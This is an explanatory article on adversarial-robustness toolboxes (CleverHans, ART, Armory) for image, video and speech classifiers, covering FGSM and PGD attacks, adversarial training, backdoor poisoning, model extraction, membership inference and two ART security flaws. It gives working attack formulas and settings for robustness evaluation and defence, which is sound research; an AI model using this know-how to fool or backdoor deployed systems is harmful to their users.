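# Standard adversarial attack toolboxes: CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Armory and AutoAttack

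## How is a model's robustness to adversarial examples measured?

Adversarial attack toolboxes are software for testing how well a machine learning model withstands inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) are libraries of attacks, Armory is a testbed that runs whole evaluations, and AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks whose combined result became the standard measure of robustness for image classifiers. These tools are usually used to measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the attack.

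Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for an input given a small, deliberate change so that a model gets it wrong. They found a hard-to-see change of this kind for every image they tried, and such changes made the image classifier AlexNet label a set of unrelated photographs "ostrich". On handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth that size left none. Testing a model on noisy images therefore reveals little about its worst case, and testers have to search for inputs that make it fail.

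### Threat models and perturbation budgets

Testing a model's robustness requires a numerical limit on how much an attacker may change an input. This limit is part of the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Without limits on the attacker's capabilities, a claim of robustness is trivially false, since the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

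Most of the work on image classifiers uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually work with them rescaled to 0 to 1. The most common threat model lets the attacker change every number by up to 8/255 on the rescaled range, which is eight levels on the original one, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

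Here x is the original image and δ is the change, or perturbation, made to it. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value, and the limit on it is the perturbation budget, ε. The rule above then becomes ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε with ε = 8/255, and the images that satisfy it make up the "ε-ball" around x. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 permits a change of half the full range to one value, or of a little over two levels to all 3,072 values. A perturbation that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 everywhere has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Budgets under the two norms are not comparable, so a robust accuracy means very little without its norm and ε.

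Neither norm captures what attackers care about. The author of a malicious program, for example, needs it to keep working but has no reason to keep the edits small. Carlini and colleagues concede that such threat models are highly limited, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. A model that withstands tiny changes may still fail against those attackers. A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that once every value may move by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn any image uniformly grey.

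### The attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and answers with the class that has the highest. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The cross-entropy loss measures how little probability the correct class y receives:

$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

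It is about 0.1 when the model gives the right class a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when it gives it 0.1. Training lowers this loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The second constraint keeps every value within the valid pixel range (d is 3,072 for CIFAR-10).

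The loss is a proxy for the attacker's aim, which is to make the model misclassify the input. Suppose a model with ten classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.4. The model is wrong if another class has 0.5 and right if the other nine share the remaining 0.6 equally, but the loss is the same in both cases. An attack can increase the loss greatly without changing the predicted class.

Szegedy and colleagues had posed the problem the other way round, looking for the smallest δ that produces a given wrong label. Both forms are in use. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) calls attacks of Szegedy's form minimum-norm and the others fixed-budget. It also discusses curves that plot robust accuracy over many budgets.

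The simplest fixed-budget attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to make the loss grow, and then moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

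Clipping then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With a large ε of 0.25, this one step gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9% on handwritten digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples using a linear model, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have an average absolute value of m and every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so the typical shift is under 2m when the weights are equal in size. The adversarial shift grows with the number of inputs but the ℓ∞ norm of the change does not, so images, which have thousands of values, are easy to attack.

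FGSM trusts the gradient at the starting point to hold across the entire ε-ball. Its designers wanted speed, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) warns that the method does not look for the closest adversarial example. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

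The symbol Π stands for projection, which returns the image to the nearest allowed point. Under the ℓ∞ norm, projection clips each value to its allowed range. With α = 2/255, a value of 120 may rise to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and a fifth step to 130 is clipped back to 128. Under the ℓ2 norm, the attack follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and shrinks δ back to length ε whenever it exceeds that length. PGD often starts from a random point in the ball, and repeated runs from different points give it more chances to find an adversarial example.

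The number of steps projected gradient descent needs depends heavily on the model. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended classifier of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at ε = 4/255 and needed a median of three steps per image. Most successful attacks on defended models also succeed early, but some images require thousands of steps, and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

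### Adversarial training

Most of the robust models in this field owe their robustness to adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of training images, PGD first looks for perturbations that raise the loss, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem, with the attack as the inner maximisation and training as the outer minimisation:

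$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

where θ stands for the weights. The quality of the inner attack matters. When they trained with FGSM at a large ε, the network overfitted to FGSM's narrow set of examples and had no robustness to PGD at all.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered images. One CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Later models have done much better. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, after training with 300 million extra synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, still reports a substantial gap in clean accuracy, especially on harder datasets.

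### White-box, black-box and transfer attacks

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which use the model's own gradients and so require access to the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be full probabilities or just the predicted class, and searches by trial and error. A transfer attack requires even less access, because the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and then tries them on the real one. The attack taxonomy from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), also lists transferability under its own heading, alongside white-box and black-box evasion. Transfer works because different networks make some of the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial images of digits for one small network and fed them to another with a similar design, which misclassified 20.3% of them, although somewhat stronger random noise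 caused it no errors.

Mądry and colleagues ran several of these attacks against one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, always with a budget of eight levels:

| Attack | Source of the gradients | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The model itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The model itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The model itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
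| PGD, 7 steps | The same network with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Every row tests the same model. An evaluation that used only the attack in the last row would have found almost no loss of accuracy. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes a more extreme case, in which a model's accuracy hardly changed under a transfer attack but fell to 0% under a direct one.

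Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing, in which the attacker knows everything about the defence except small, replaceable secrets such as fresh random numbers. Robustness to that attacker implies robustness to weaker ones, but not the reverse. Cryptographers apply the same principle when they publish an algorithm and keep only the key secret.

### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

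The true robust accuracy of a model is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and would still classify correctly under every allowed perturbation. Papers often also report an attack success rate, whose denominator varies. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Cinà and colleagues divide by the whole dataset, so images already misclassified can count as successes. For the 20-step PGD result above, the attack success rate is 47.5% under the first convention and 54.2% under the second.

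Testing every allowed perturbation is infeasible. With whole brightness levels, each value in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings within the budget, which allows up to about 10^3780 images. Evaluators instead run an attack, which searches for an allowed image that the model misclassifies. If the attack finds one, the model is not robust on that input, and anyone can check this by measuring the perturbation δ and running the model. If the attack finds none, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. Measured robust accuracy counts both cases as robust, so, barring errors in the test itself, it is equal to or higher than the true figure.

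Clean accuracy on a test set is an unbiased estimate that gets more precise as the test set grows. Uesato and colleagues point out that a loss measured with a particular attack is biased in the model's favour, and that, unlike sampling error, this bias can't be removed by adding test images, only by using a better attack. The bias can be very large. They tested PixelDefend, a defence that tries to clean an image before classifying it, and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% under the earlier style of evaluation to below 10%. A common reason for such drops is gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

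To certify robustness, a verifier tries to prove, for one input at a time, that no perturbation in the ball can change the model's answer. Interval bound propagation, for example, passes the whole range of allowed pixel values through the network layer by layer and checks whether the lowest possible logit of the correct class exceeds the highest possible logit of every other class. The share of inputs that are correctly classified and proven robust is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, because the verifier may fail on inputs that are in fact robust. As Jung and Szyller observe, a single adversarial example inside the certified region refutes a certificate, whereas a reported robust accuracy of 46% already allows for many failures. The lower bound from certification can be close to the upper bound from attacks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness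 via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 model for certification at 8/255 and proved 35.84% of the validation images robust, while 36.69% survived AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Its clean accuracy, however, was only 53.69%. The adversarially trained model from which it learned had 73.55% clean accuracy and kept 41.99% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images robust within its 1,000-second limit, so attacks are in practice the only way to measure the robustness of models like this one.

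## What do CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox do?

CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) are free Python libraries of ready-made attacks, so researchers do not have to write their own. A model's measured robust accuracy depends on the attack's code as well as on the model. If a programmer makes a mistake in PGD, for example by clipping the image to too narrow a range, the attack finds fewer adversarial examples and the model looks more robust than it is. A good defence would also produce a high score, so the evaluator cannot detect the mistake from the score alone.

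### CleverHans

CleverHans shares its name with a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) likens the horse to machine learning models, which often get the right answer for the wrong reason. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) describe the software in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. The report has 26 authors from Pennsylvania State University, Google Brain and more than a dozen other institutions. Several of them had invented attacks that the library contains, including Goodfellow, who co-invented FGSM.

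Papernot and colleagues wrote CleverHans to make benchmarks comparable. When two teams test their models with different attack code, a high accuracy may come from a robust model or from a weak implementation of the attack. CleverHans therefore provides standard reference implementations that everyone can run, and developers can use the same code for adversarial training. Shared code is also more reliable than a published formula. The CleverHans technical report prints the FGSM formula without its sign function, so anyone who programmed the attack from that page would get a different perturbation.

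Version 2.1.0 has eleven attacks, including FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and SPSA. The Carlini-Wagner attack is a slow but powerful search for the smallest change that causes an error. SPSA estimates gradients by comparing the model's outputs for nearby inputs, so it works even when the model's gradients are useless. The only defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on the average of its losses on ordinary and adversarial images.

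The CleverHans developers raise the library's major version number whenever a bug fix changes a benchmark result, whereas most software projects treat a bug fix as a minor update. Papernot and colleagues advise researchers to compare only results from the same major version, and to report the version, the attacks and every setting. Users supply their own test data and have to describe how they prepared it.

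Papernot and colleagues also assured researchers that a high accuracy measured with CleverHans corresponds to a robust model, and Goodfellow told readers that they could be "sure that your model is robust to the best known attacks". Both claims are too strong, because correct code removes only one cause of weak attacks. The user still decides which attacks to run and with what settings. Papernot and colleagues' own example of how to report a result is an accuracy of 97.9% under FGSM with an ε of 0.3. A network can withstand FGSM and still fail completely against PGD, so such a result is very weak evidence of robustness even if the code is flawless.

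The way users call an attack has changed. CleverHans's first version required Google's TensorFlow framework, and some of its models also used Keras, a simpler interface to it. The next major release, according to CleverHans's release notes, made Keras optional and added the Carlini-Wagner attack and black-box attacks. In these older versions an attack was an object. The user created it from a model and called its `generate()` method, which returned a symbolic expression that TensorFlow evaluated later. Version 4 has plain functions instead. In IRT SystemX's copy of the source code, PGD takes the model as a function that returns logits, followed by the images and the settings:

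```
x_adv = projected_gradient_descent(model_fn, x, eps=8/255,
            eps_iter=2/255, nb_iter=100, norm=np.inf)
```

According to its README, CleverHans 4.0.0 works with PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow 2, with a separate folder of code for each. This version came out on 24 July 2021, according to Snyk's *cleverhans* page, and is still the latest release. The CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto maintains the library. When Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, last checked the repository, 45 issues were open and nobody had added code for almost two years, although the README describes the library as under continual development. The attacks still run, but anyone who needs methods from the past five years has to use another library.

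### How ART connects attacks to models

IBM researchers released ART in April 2018. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes its design. ART's central component is a wrapper, now called an estimator. Every machine learning framework has its own commands for running a model and computing gradients. The estimator translates these into a few standard methods, and the attacks use only those methods, so the same attack code works whether the model runs in PyTorch or TensorFlow.

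| Method of the estimator | What it returns | What uses it |
|---|---|---|
| `predict` | Probabilities or logits for each class | All attacks, including black-box ones |
| `loss_gradient` | How the loss changes with each input value | FGSM, PGD |
| `class_gradient` | How each class's probability or logit changes with each input value | Attacks and metrics that compare classes |
| `get_trees` | The decision trees inside a model | Attacks on tree-based models |

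The methods a model supports determine which attacks can run on it. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, has no gradients for PGD to use, but black-box attacks need only its predictions. ART can also wrap a Python function that takes an input and returns a prediction, such as one that queries a remote service.

A user can also attach defences to the estimator, which affects the gradients. Feature squeezing, for example, rounds pixel values to a few levels. With eight levels, every value from about 0.43 to 0.57 becomes 0.43, so a small change within that range has no effect on the model and the exact gradient is zero. An attack that followed this gradient would never change the image, even if adversarial examples existed nearby. ART computes gradients backwards through a defence where it can and uses an approximation where it cannot, such as treating the rounding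 as if it left the image unchanged. A poor approximation weakens the attack and makes the defence look more effective than it is.

The Expectation over Transformation wrapper is used to attack models that randomly transform their input. It averages the predictions and gradients over many random transformations, which gives the attack a steadier direction. Another wrapper hides the true gradients and estimates them from a set number of predictions, as a black-box attacker would have to.

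An attack in ART is an object that holds an estimator and the attack's settings. Its `generate()` method takes an array of inputs and returns an array of altered inputs with the same shape. All attacks share this form, so a user can switch attacks by changing one line.

CleverHans and ART sometimes use different algorithms for attacks with the same name. The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) tries to change as few pixel values as possible and searches at each step for the best pair to change. A CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million such pairs. Nicolae and colleagues observed that, because the class probabilities add up to 1, the best pair is simply the two values with the largest gradients for the target class, so ART searches only 3,072 numbers. This makes the attack faster and still selects the same pair. Other differences can change the result. CleverHans runs the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack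 with the Adam optimiser, as the attack's inventors did, while ART uses gradient descent with a line search. ART's ℓ∞ version solves a different problem from the original, partly because the original could exceed the budget.

### Four kinds of threat

CleverHans deals with adversarial examples, which the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) calls evasion. ART also covers poisoning, extraction and inference, which IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page briefly defines.

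**Evasion** changes a model's behaviour by modifying its input. Applying PGD to a photograph is the standard example. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists more than fifty entries under this heading, although some are versions of the same attack for different frameworks. The entries include attacks on speech recognition, object detection and malware detection, and a version of AutoAttack.

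**Poisoning** changes the training data. Nicolae and colleagues describe a network that read street signs well but mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign if the stop sign had a special sticker on it. The attacker had planted this backdoor by adding malicious examples to the training set. Testing the network on ordinary signs would not have revealed the backdoor.

**Extraction** copies a model by querying it. ART's CopycatCNN attack sends images to the target, records the outputs and trains a new network on them. Since version 1.5.1, the new network can learn from the target's probabilities as well as its predicted classes, according to NewReleases' copy of the release notes. An attacker can then use the copy for transfer attacks on the original.

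**Inference** reveals private facts about the training data. A membership inference attack guesses whether a record was in the training set. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, a correct guess shows that the person was a patient. IBM Research ran this attack on a random forest trained on the Adult census data, once without protection and four times with privacy protections of varying strength. The two models with the strongest protections had test accuracies of 0.81 and 0.79.

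### Defences and metrics

The project's page at the Linux Foundation, which now hosts the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, counts 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules. The defences fall into five groups:

- Preprocessors alter the input before the model sees it, for example with JPEG compression.
- Postprocessors alter the output, for example by rounding the probabilities so that they tell an extraction attacker less.
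- Trainers change how the model learns, as adversarial training does.
- Transformers turn a trained model into a new one that should be harder to attack.
- Detectors flag suspicious inputs or training data.

ART includes defences so that people can use and test them, and a defence's inclusion isn't evidence that it works. For example, PixelDefend is in the library even though Uesato and colleagues largely defeated it.

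Activation clustering, a detector for backdoors, leaves much of the judgement to its user. It runs the training data through the network, records the activity of the last hidden layer and groups the records by the class that the network chose. It then splits each class into two clusters. The network assigns images with a backdoor trigger to a class for a different reason from ordinary images, so they tend to form their own cluster. In an example by Nicolae and colleagues, one cluster of images classified as fives contained handwritten fours with a small dot in the corner. Because the method produces two clusters even when the data is clean, the user has to decide whether one of them is poisoned, based on their sizes, the distance between them or the images themselves.

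ART also has metrics that summarise a model's robustness in one number. Empirical robustness is the average size of the perturbations with which an attack succeeded, relative to the size of the input:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \frac{\|x'_i - x_i\|_p}{\|x_i\|_p}$$

Here $x'_i$ is the altered version of input $x_i$, and $I$ contains only the inputs on which the attack succeeded, so the score can be misleading. Suppose an attack succeeds on one image in a hundred for model A, with a relative change of 1%, and on all hundred for model B, with a relative change of 2%. Model B gets the higher score, although model A is far more robust.

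The CLEVER score needs no particular attack. It estimates a distance within which no perturbation can change the model's answer. Suppose the model prefers class c to class j, and the logit of c exceeds that of j by 6. If this lead can shrink by at most 20 for each unit of perturbation, then no perturbation shorter than 6/20 = 0.3 can make the model prefer j. For most networks there is no formula for the maximum rate. CLEVER therefore samples random points within a distance R of the image, measures how steeply the lead changes at each one and keeps the steepest value from every batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has an upper limit, to these values and takes the estimated limit $\hat{\mu}$ as the maximum rate:

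$$\gamma = \min\left\{ \frac{Z_c(x) - Z_j(x)}{\hat{\mu}},\; R \right\}$$

where Z stands for the logits. To cover all possible errors, ART computes γ for every other class j and takes the lowest. The result resembles the certificates from interval bound propagation, but it is an estimate, because the sample may miss a small region where the lead falls much faster. In that case the true safe distance is shorter than γ.

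### One evaluation, step by step

The following pseudocode measures the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255:

```
model = load_trained_network()

classifier = PyTorchClassifier(model, loss=cross_entropy,
                 input_shape=(3, 32, 32), nb_classes=10,
                 clip_values=(0, 1))

attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(classifier, norm=inf,
             eps=8/255, eps_step=2/255,
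             max_iter=100, num_random_init=5)

x_adv = attack.generate(x_test, y_test)

right_before = classifier.predict(x_test) gives y_test
right_after  = classifier.predict(x_adv)  gives y_test
robust_accuracy = share of images right both before and after
```

The first lines load the model and wrap it. The attack then starts from five random points around each image and takes up to 100 steps from each point. The last lines count the images that the network still classifies correctly. If the network classified 8,730 of 10,000 test images correctly before the attack and 4,580 of those afterwards, its robust accuracy is 4,580 out of 10,000, or 45.8%.

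Every setting in this code is the user's choice. The defaults below come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation for PGD.

| Choice | ART's default | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The user supplies it with the model | Cross-entropy |
| Norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ |
| Budget ε | 0.3 | 8/255 (about 0.03) |
| Step size | 0.1 | 2/255 (about 0.008) |
| Iterations | 100 | 100 |
| Random starts | 0, so one run from the original image | 5 |
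| Labels | The model's own predictions | The true classes |

The default budget is almost ten times the 8/255 usually used for CIFAR-10, so most users will change it. They also have to reduce the step size, because a step of 0.1 is more than three times a budget of 8/255. Each step would move nearly every pixel value to one end of its allowed range, and the attack could never try the values in between.

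More iterations and more starts make the search more thorough but take longer, and even the 100 steps here may be too few for some images. The loss determines the direction of every step. When a model is so confident that the computer rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is zero and gives the attack no direction. A loss based on the logits avoids this.

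The scale of the images is easy to get wrong. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the user still enters ε = 8/255, the attacker may change each value by only 0.03 of a brightness level, and almost every model will look robust. Normalisation can cause a subtler form of this mistake. If a network expects pixel values divided by 0.25, and the user divides them before passing the images to ART, a budget of 8/255 permits a change of only two brightness levels instead of eight. ART can do the division inside the estimator, so that the budget applies to the original pixel values.

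ART's default for labels can also inflate measured robustness. Unless the user supplies the true labels, an untargeted attack pushes each image away from the class the model predicts. If that prediction is already wrong, the attack may change it to the right class, and a user who measures only accuracy on the altered images would count the image as robust. Nicolae and colleagues advise against supplying true labels because of "label leaking", in which a perturbation computed from the true label reveals that label. This is mainly a danger when a model trains on one-step attacks and learns to recognise their perturbations. For a PGD evaluation, it is safer to supply the true labels and count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly both before and after the attack.

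Even with sensible settings, the result is an upper bound from a single attack. ART doesn't warn the user if PGD fails because of gradient masking, and its output has the same form whether the attack was strong or weak.

### Foolbox, Torchattacks and AdvLib

Several other libraries do the same job as CleverHans. Foolbox offers noise-based and gradient-based attacks under several norms, and *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) used it alongside ART. Torchattacks works only with PyTorch and follows its conventions. Its PGD defaults suit CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and a random start. It takes 10 steps by default and ART takes 100, so two people who rely on the defaults will run quite different attacks under the same name. AdvLib is a smaller library by Jérôme Rony, and Ecosyste.ms lists its version 0.2.2, from October 2024. SecML-Torch lets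 users choose between its own version of PGD, Foolbox's and AdvLib's.

### ART's move to the Linux Foundation and its present state

IBM donated ART to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's branch for artificial intelligence, two years after releasing it. An LF AI committee voted on 18 June 2020 to host the project, according to Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic of IBM, and IBM transferred it in July. LF AI (2020) announced it that September as an "incubation" project, its category for newcomers. LF AI, now LF AI & Data, later promoted ART to "graduate" status, citing its open governance and wide adoption. By March 2025, the Linux Foundation's *AI Trust & Ethics Toolkits* counted 696 contributors from 72 organisations. The US military research agency DARPA funded part of the work, and Armory runs ART's attacks in its evaluations.

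People still use ART widely, but its development has slowed. According to NewReleases' copy of the release notes, version 1.20.0 added a robustness metric that draws on generative models and support for newer versions of YOLO, a family of object detectors. It also removed support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, an older framework, so evaluations that rely on them need an earlier version of ART. Version 1.20.1 followed on 7 July 2025, and in June 2026 pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page still showed it as the latest, with about 28,000 downloads in the previous 30 days. That same month, OpenTrain, which tracks research code, found that the repository had last changed about 180 days earlier.

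Bugs in the library can distort an evaluation. NewReleases' copy of the ART 1.19.2 release notes describes a bug in the wrapper for PyTorch object detectors. Each time the wrapper computed a loss or gradient for an attack, it also updated the detector's batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. These updates made the gradients inaccurate and gradually changed the model during the test. Object detector tests run with an affected version are worth repeating with a newer one.

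A more recent flaw affects the security of the evaluator's computer. NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database dated 12 May 2026, covers all versions through 1.20.1. The component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine learning jobs on clusters of servers, loads model files with PyTorch's `torch.load()` but without the option that restricts it to plain weights. Such files can use pickle, a Python format that can contain commands as well as data, so an attacker who puts a malicious file where the evaluation loads its model from can run any program on the machine.

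releasealert.dev lists a second flaw in the same component, which passes some command-line settings to `eval()`, a function that executes text as Python code. It rates both flaws 9.8 out of 10 for severity, while NIST had not yet given the first one a score of its own. People who use ART only as a library on their own computer do not run the faulty component. The danger is greatest for services that test models from strangers, and as of June 2026 they had no later release of ART to switch to.

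## What does Armory add to a library of attacks?

A library such as ART supplies the attacks, and its users write the rest of the evaluation. They load the data, wrap the model, choose the settings and calculate the score. Two teams that do this differently can get different results from the same PGD code. Armory, a testbed from the US company Two Six Technologies, covers these steps too. It reads a whole evaluation from one configuration file and runs it in a Docker container, which packages Python and the other software in fixed versions. Anyone with the file, the container and the model can repeat the test.

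Armory relies on ART for its attacks. According to Armory's documentation, all its attacks and defences are subclasses of ART's, so they accept the same commands and an evaluator can swap one for another by editing the configuration file.

### One configuration file

This simplified configuration attacks a CIFAR-10 network with the same PGD settings as the ART example above, and adds JPEG compression as a defence:

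```
{
  "dataset":   {"name": "cifar10", "batch_size": 64},
  "model":     {"module": "armory.baseline_models.pytorch.cifar",
                "name": "get_art_model",
                "weights_file": "my_weights.pth"},
  "attack":    {"module": "art.attacks.evasion",
                "name": "ProjectedGradientDescent",
                "knowledge": "white",
                "kwargs": {"eps": 0.0314, "eps_step": 0.0078,
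                           "max_iter": 100, "num_random_init": 5}},
  "defense":   {"module": "art.defences.preprocessor",
                "name": "JpegCompression",
                "kwargs": {"clip_values": [0, 1], "quality": 50}},
  "metric":    {"task": ["categorical_accuracy"],
                "perturbation": "linf"},
  "scenario":  {"module": "armory.scenarios.image_classification",
                "name": "ImageClassificationTask",
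                "export_samples": 10},
  "sysconfig": {"docker_image": "twosixarmory/armory:0.16.2",
                "use_gpu": true}
}
```

- `dataset` names the test data. Armory downloads and prepares it, whereas CleverHans leaves this to the user.
- `model` points to a Python function that returns the network inside an ART estimator, and to a file with its trained weights.
- `attack` gives the ART class and its settings, and `knowledge` records that the attacker is white-box. The file format has no fractions, so 8/255 becomes 0.0314.
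- `defense` names the defence in the same way. An empty field means that the model has none.
- `metric` requests the accuracy and the ℓ∞ size of the perturbations. The size is a useful check, because a value far from 0.0314 suggests a mistake in how the user scaled the images.
- `scenario` selects the code that carries out the evaluation, and here also tells it to save ten sample images.
- `sysconfig` sets the container's version and the hardware.

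The command `armory run config.json` starts the test. According to Armory's *Getting Started*, the software downloads the container, data and weights it needs, runs the model on ordinary and attacked inputs, saves the metrics in an output folder and removes the container. In this example the metrics are the accuracy before and after the attack and the size of the perturbations. The sample images come with a file of their true labels and the model's answers, so the evaluator can see which images fooled the model. To find out how much the defence contributes, the evaluator reruns the test with the `defense` field in the configuration file empty.

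None of this makes the attack stronger, so everyone who repeats a weak test will get the same inflated score.

### Scenarios

An Armory scenario combines a threat model with a task, data and metrics. Armory's *Scenarios* describes, for example, a system that classifies satellite photographs while a human operator watches casually or not at all. The attacker has to prepare in advance a single change that works on every image, either a faint pattern over the whole picture or a conspicuous patch over at most a quarter of it. A patch attack can change the pixels inside the patch by any amount, with no small ε as a limit, but can't change pixels outside it.

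The documentation also reports how the supplied models performed, with and without a simple baseline defence:

| Task and measure | Attack | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack and baseline defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs, accuracy | One faint pattern for all images | 93% | 6% | 40% |
| Satellite photographs, accuracy | One patch for all images | 93% | 23% | 21% |
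| Actions in videos, accuracy | Frame saliency, ε = 0.004 | 92% | 0% | 81% |
| Actions in videos, accuracy | PGD inside a patch, 10% of the frame | 92% | 2% | 1% |
| Climate zones from radar and optical images, accuracy | PGD inside a patch, 5% of the image | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition, word error rate | PGD, 20 dB | 10% | 46% | 53% |

The baseline defences are JPEG compression for images, video compression for videos and MP3 compression for speech. Video compression leaves 81% accuracy against frame saliency, an attack that concentrates on the frames that most affect the model's output, but only 1% against a patch. Researchers who tested only frame saliency could have concluded that the defence works. The satellite results show a similar split, and the 40% there probably overstates the defence, because the testers computed the pattern on the undefended model and never designed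 an attack against the defended one.

In the climate zone test, the attacker could alter only the radar data or only the optical data. Altering either one reduced accuracy to zero, so a second sensor gave this model no protection.

For speech, word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, so lower is better. The limit of 20 decibels means the speech has at least 100 times the power of the added noise. MP3 compression made recognition worse both with and without the attack. Word error rate gives little weight to some harmful mistakes, since adding a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A later version of Armory's *Scenarios* therefore includes attackers who try to make the transcript contradict the original while getting few words wrong, and a metric for whether the transcript keeps the original meaning.

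Armory also has poisoning scenarios. They include real defences, such as activation clustering, and two controls, a "random filter" and a "perfect filter". A detector is worthless if it does no better than random removal, and perfect removal indicates how much a detector could achieve. Other metrics measure whether a filter removes clean data mainly from a few classes, which could make the model worse at recognising those classes.

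### Printed patches and APRICOT

Attackers outside the laboratory usually can't edit the pixels that reach a model, but they can put a printed pattern, or patch, where a camera will see it. *APRICOT* (2019) presents a dataset of these patches photographed in real scenes. The patches are designed to make an object detector, a model that draws labelled boxes around the things in a picture, report an object that isn't there. They target ten kinds of object and three detectors. The dataset has 1,011 photographs of 60 patches, according to *Segment and Complete* (2021). That paper added outlines of the patches so that researchers could test defences that find and remove them.

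An attack stored as photographs can't be adapted to a new defence. The APRICOT configuration in Armory's *Adversarial Datasets* marks the attacker's knowledge as "white" but the attack as "preloaded", because the patches already exist. If a team retrains its detector, the test is only a transfer attack, because the patches were made for a different model.

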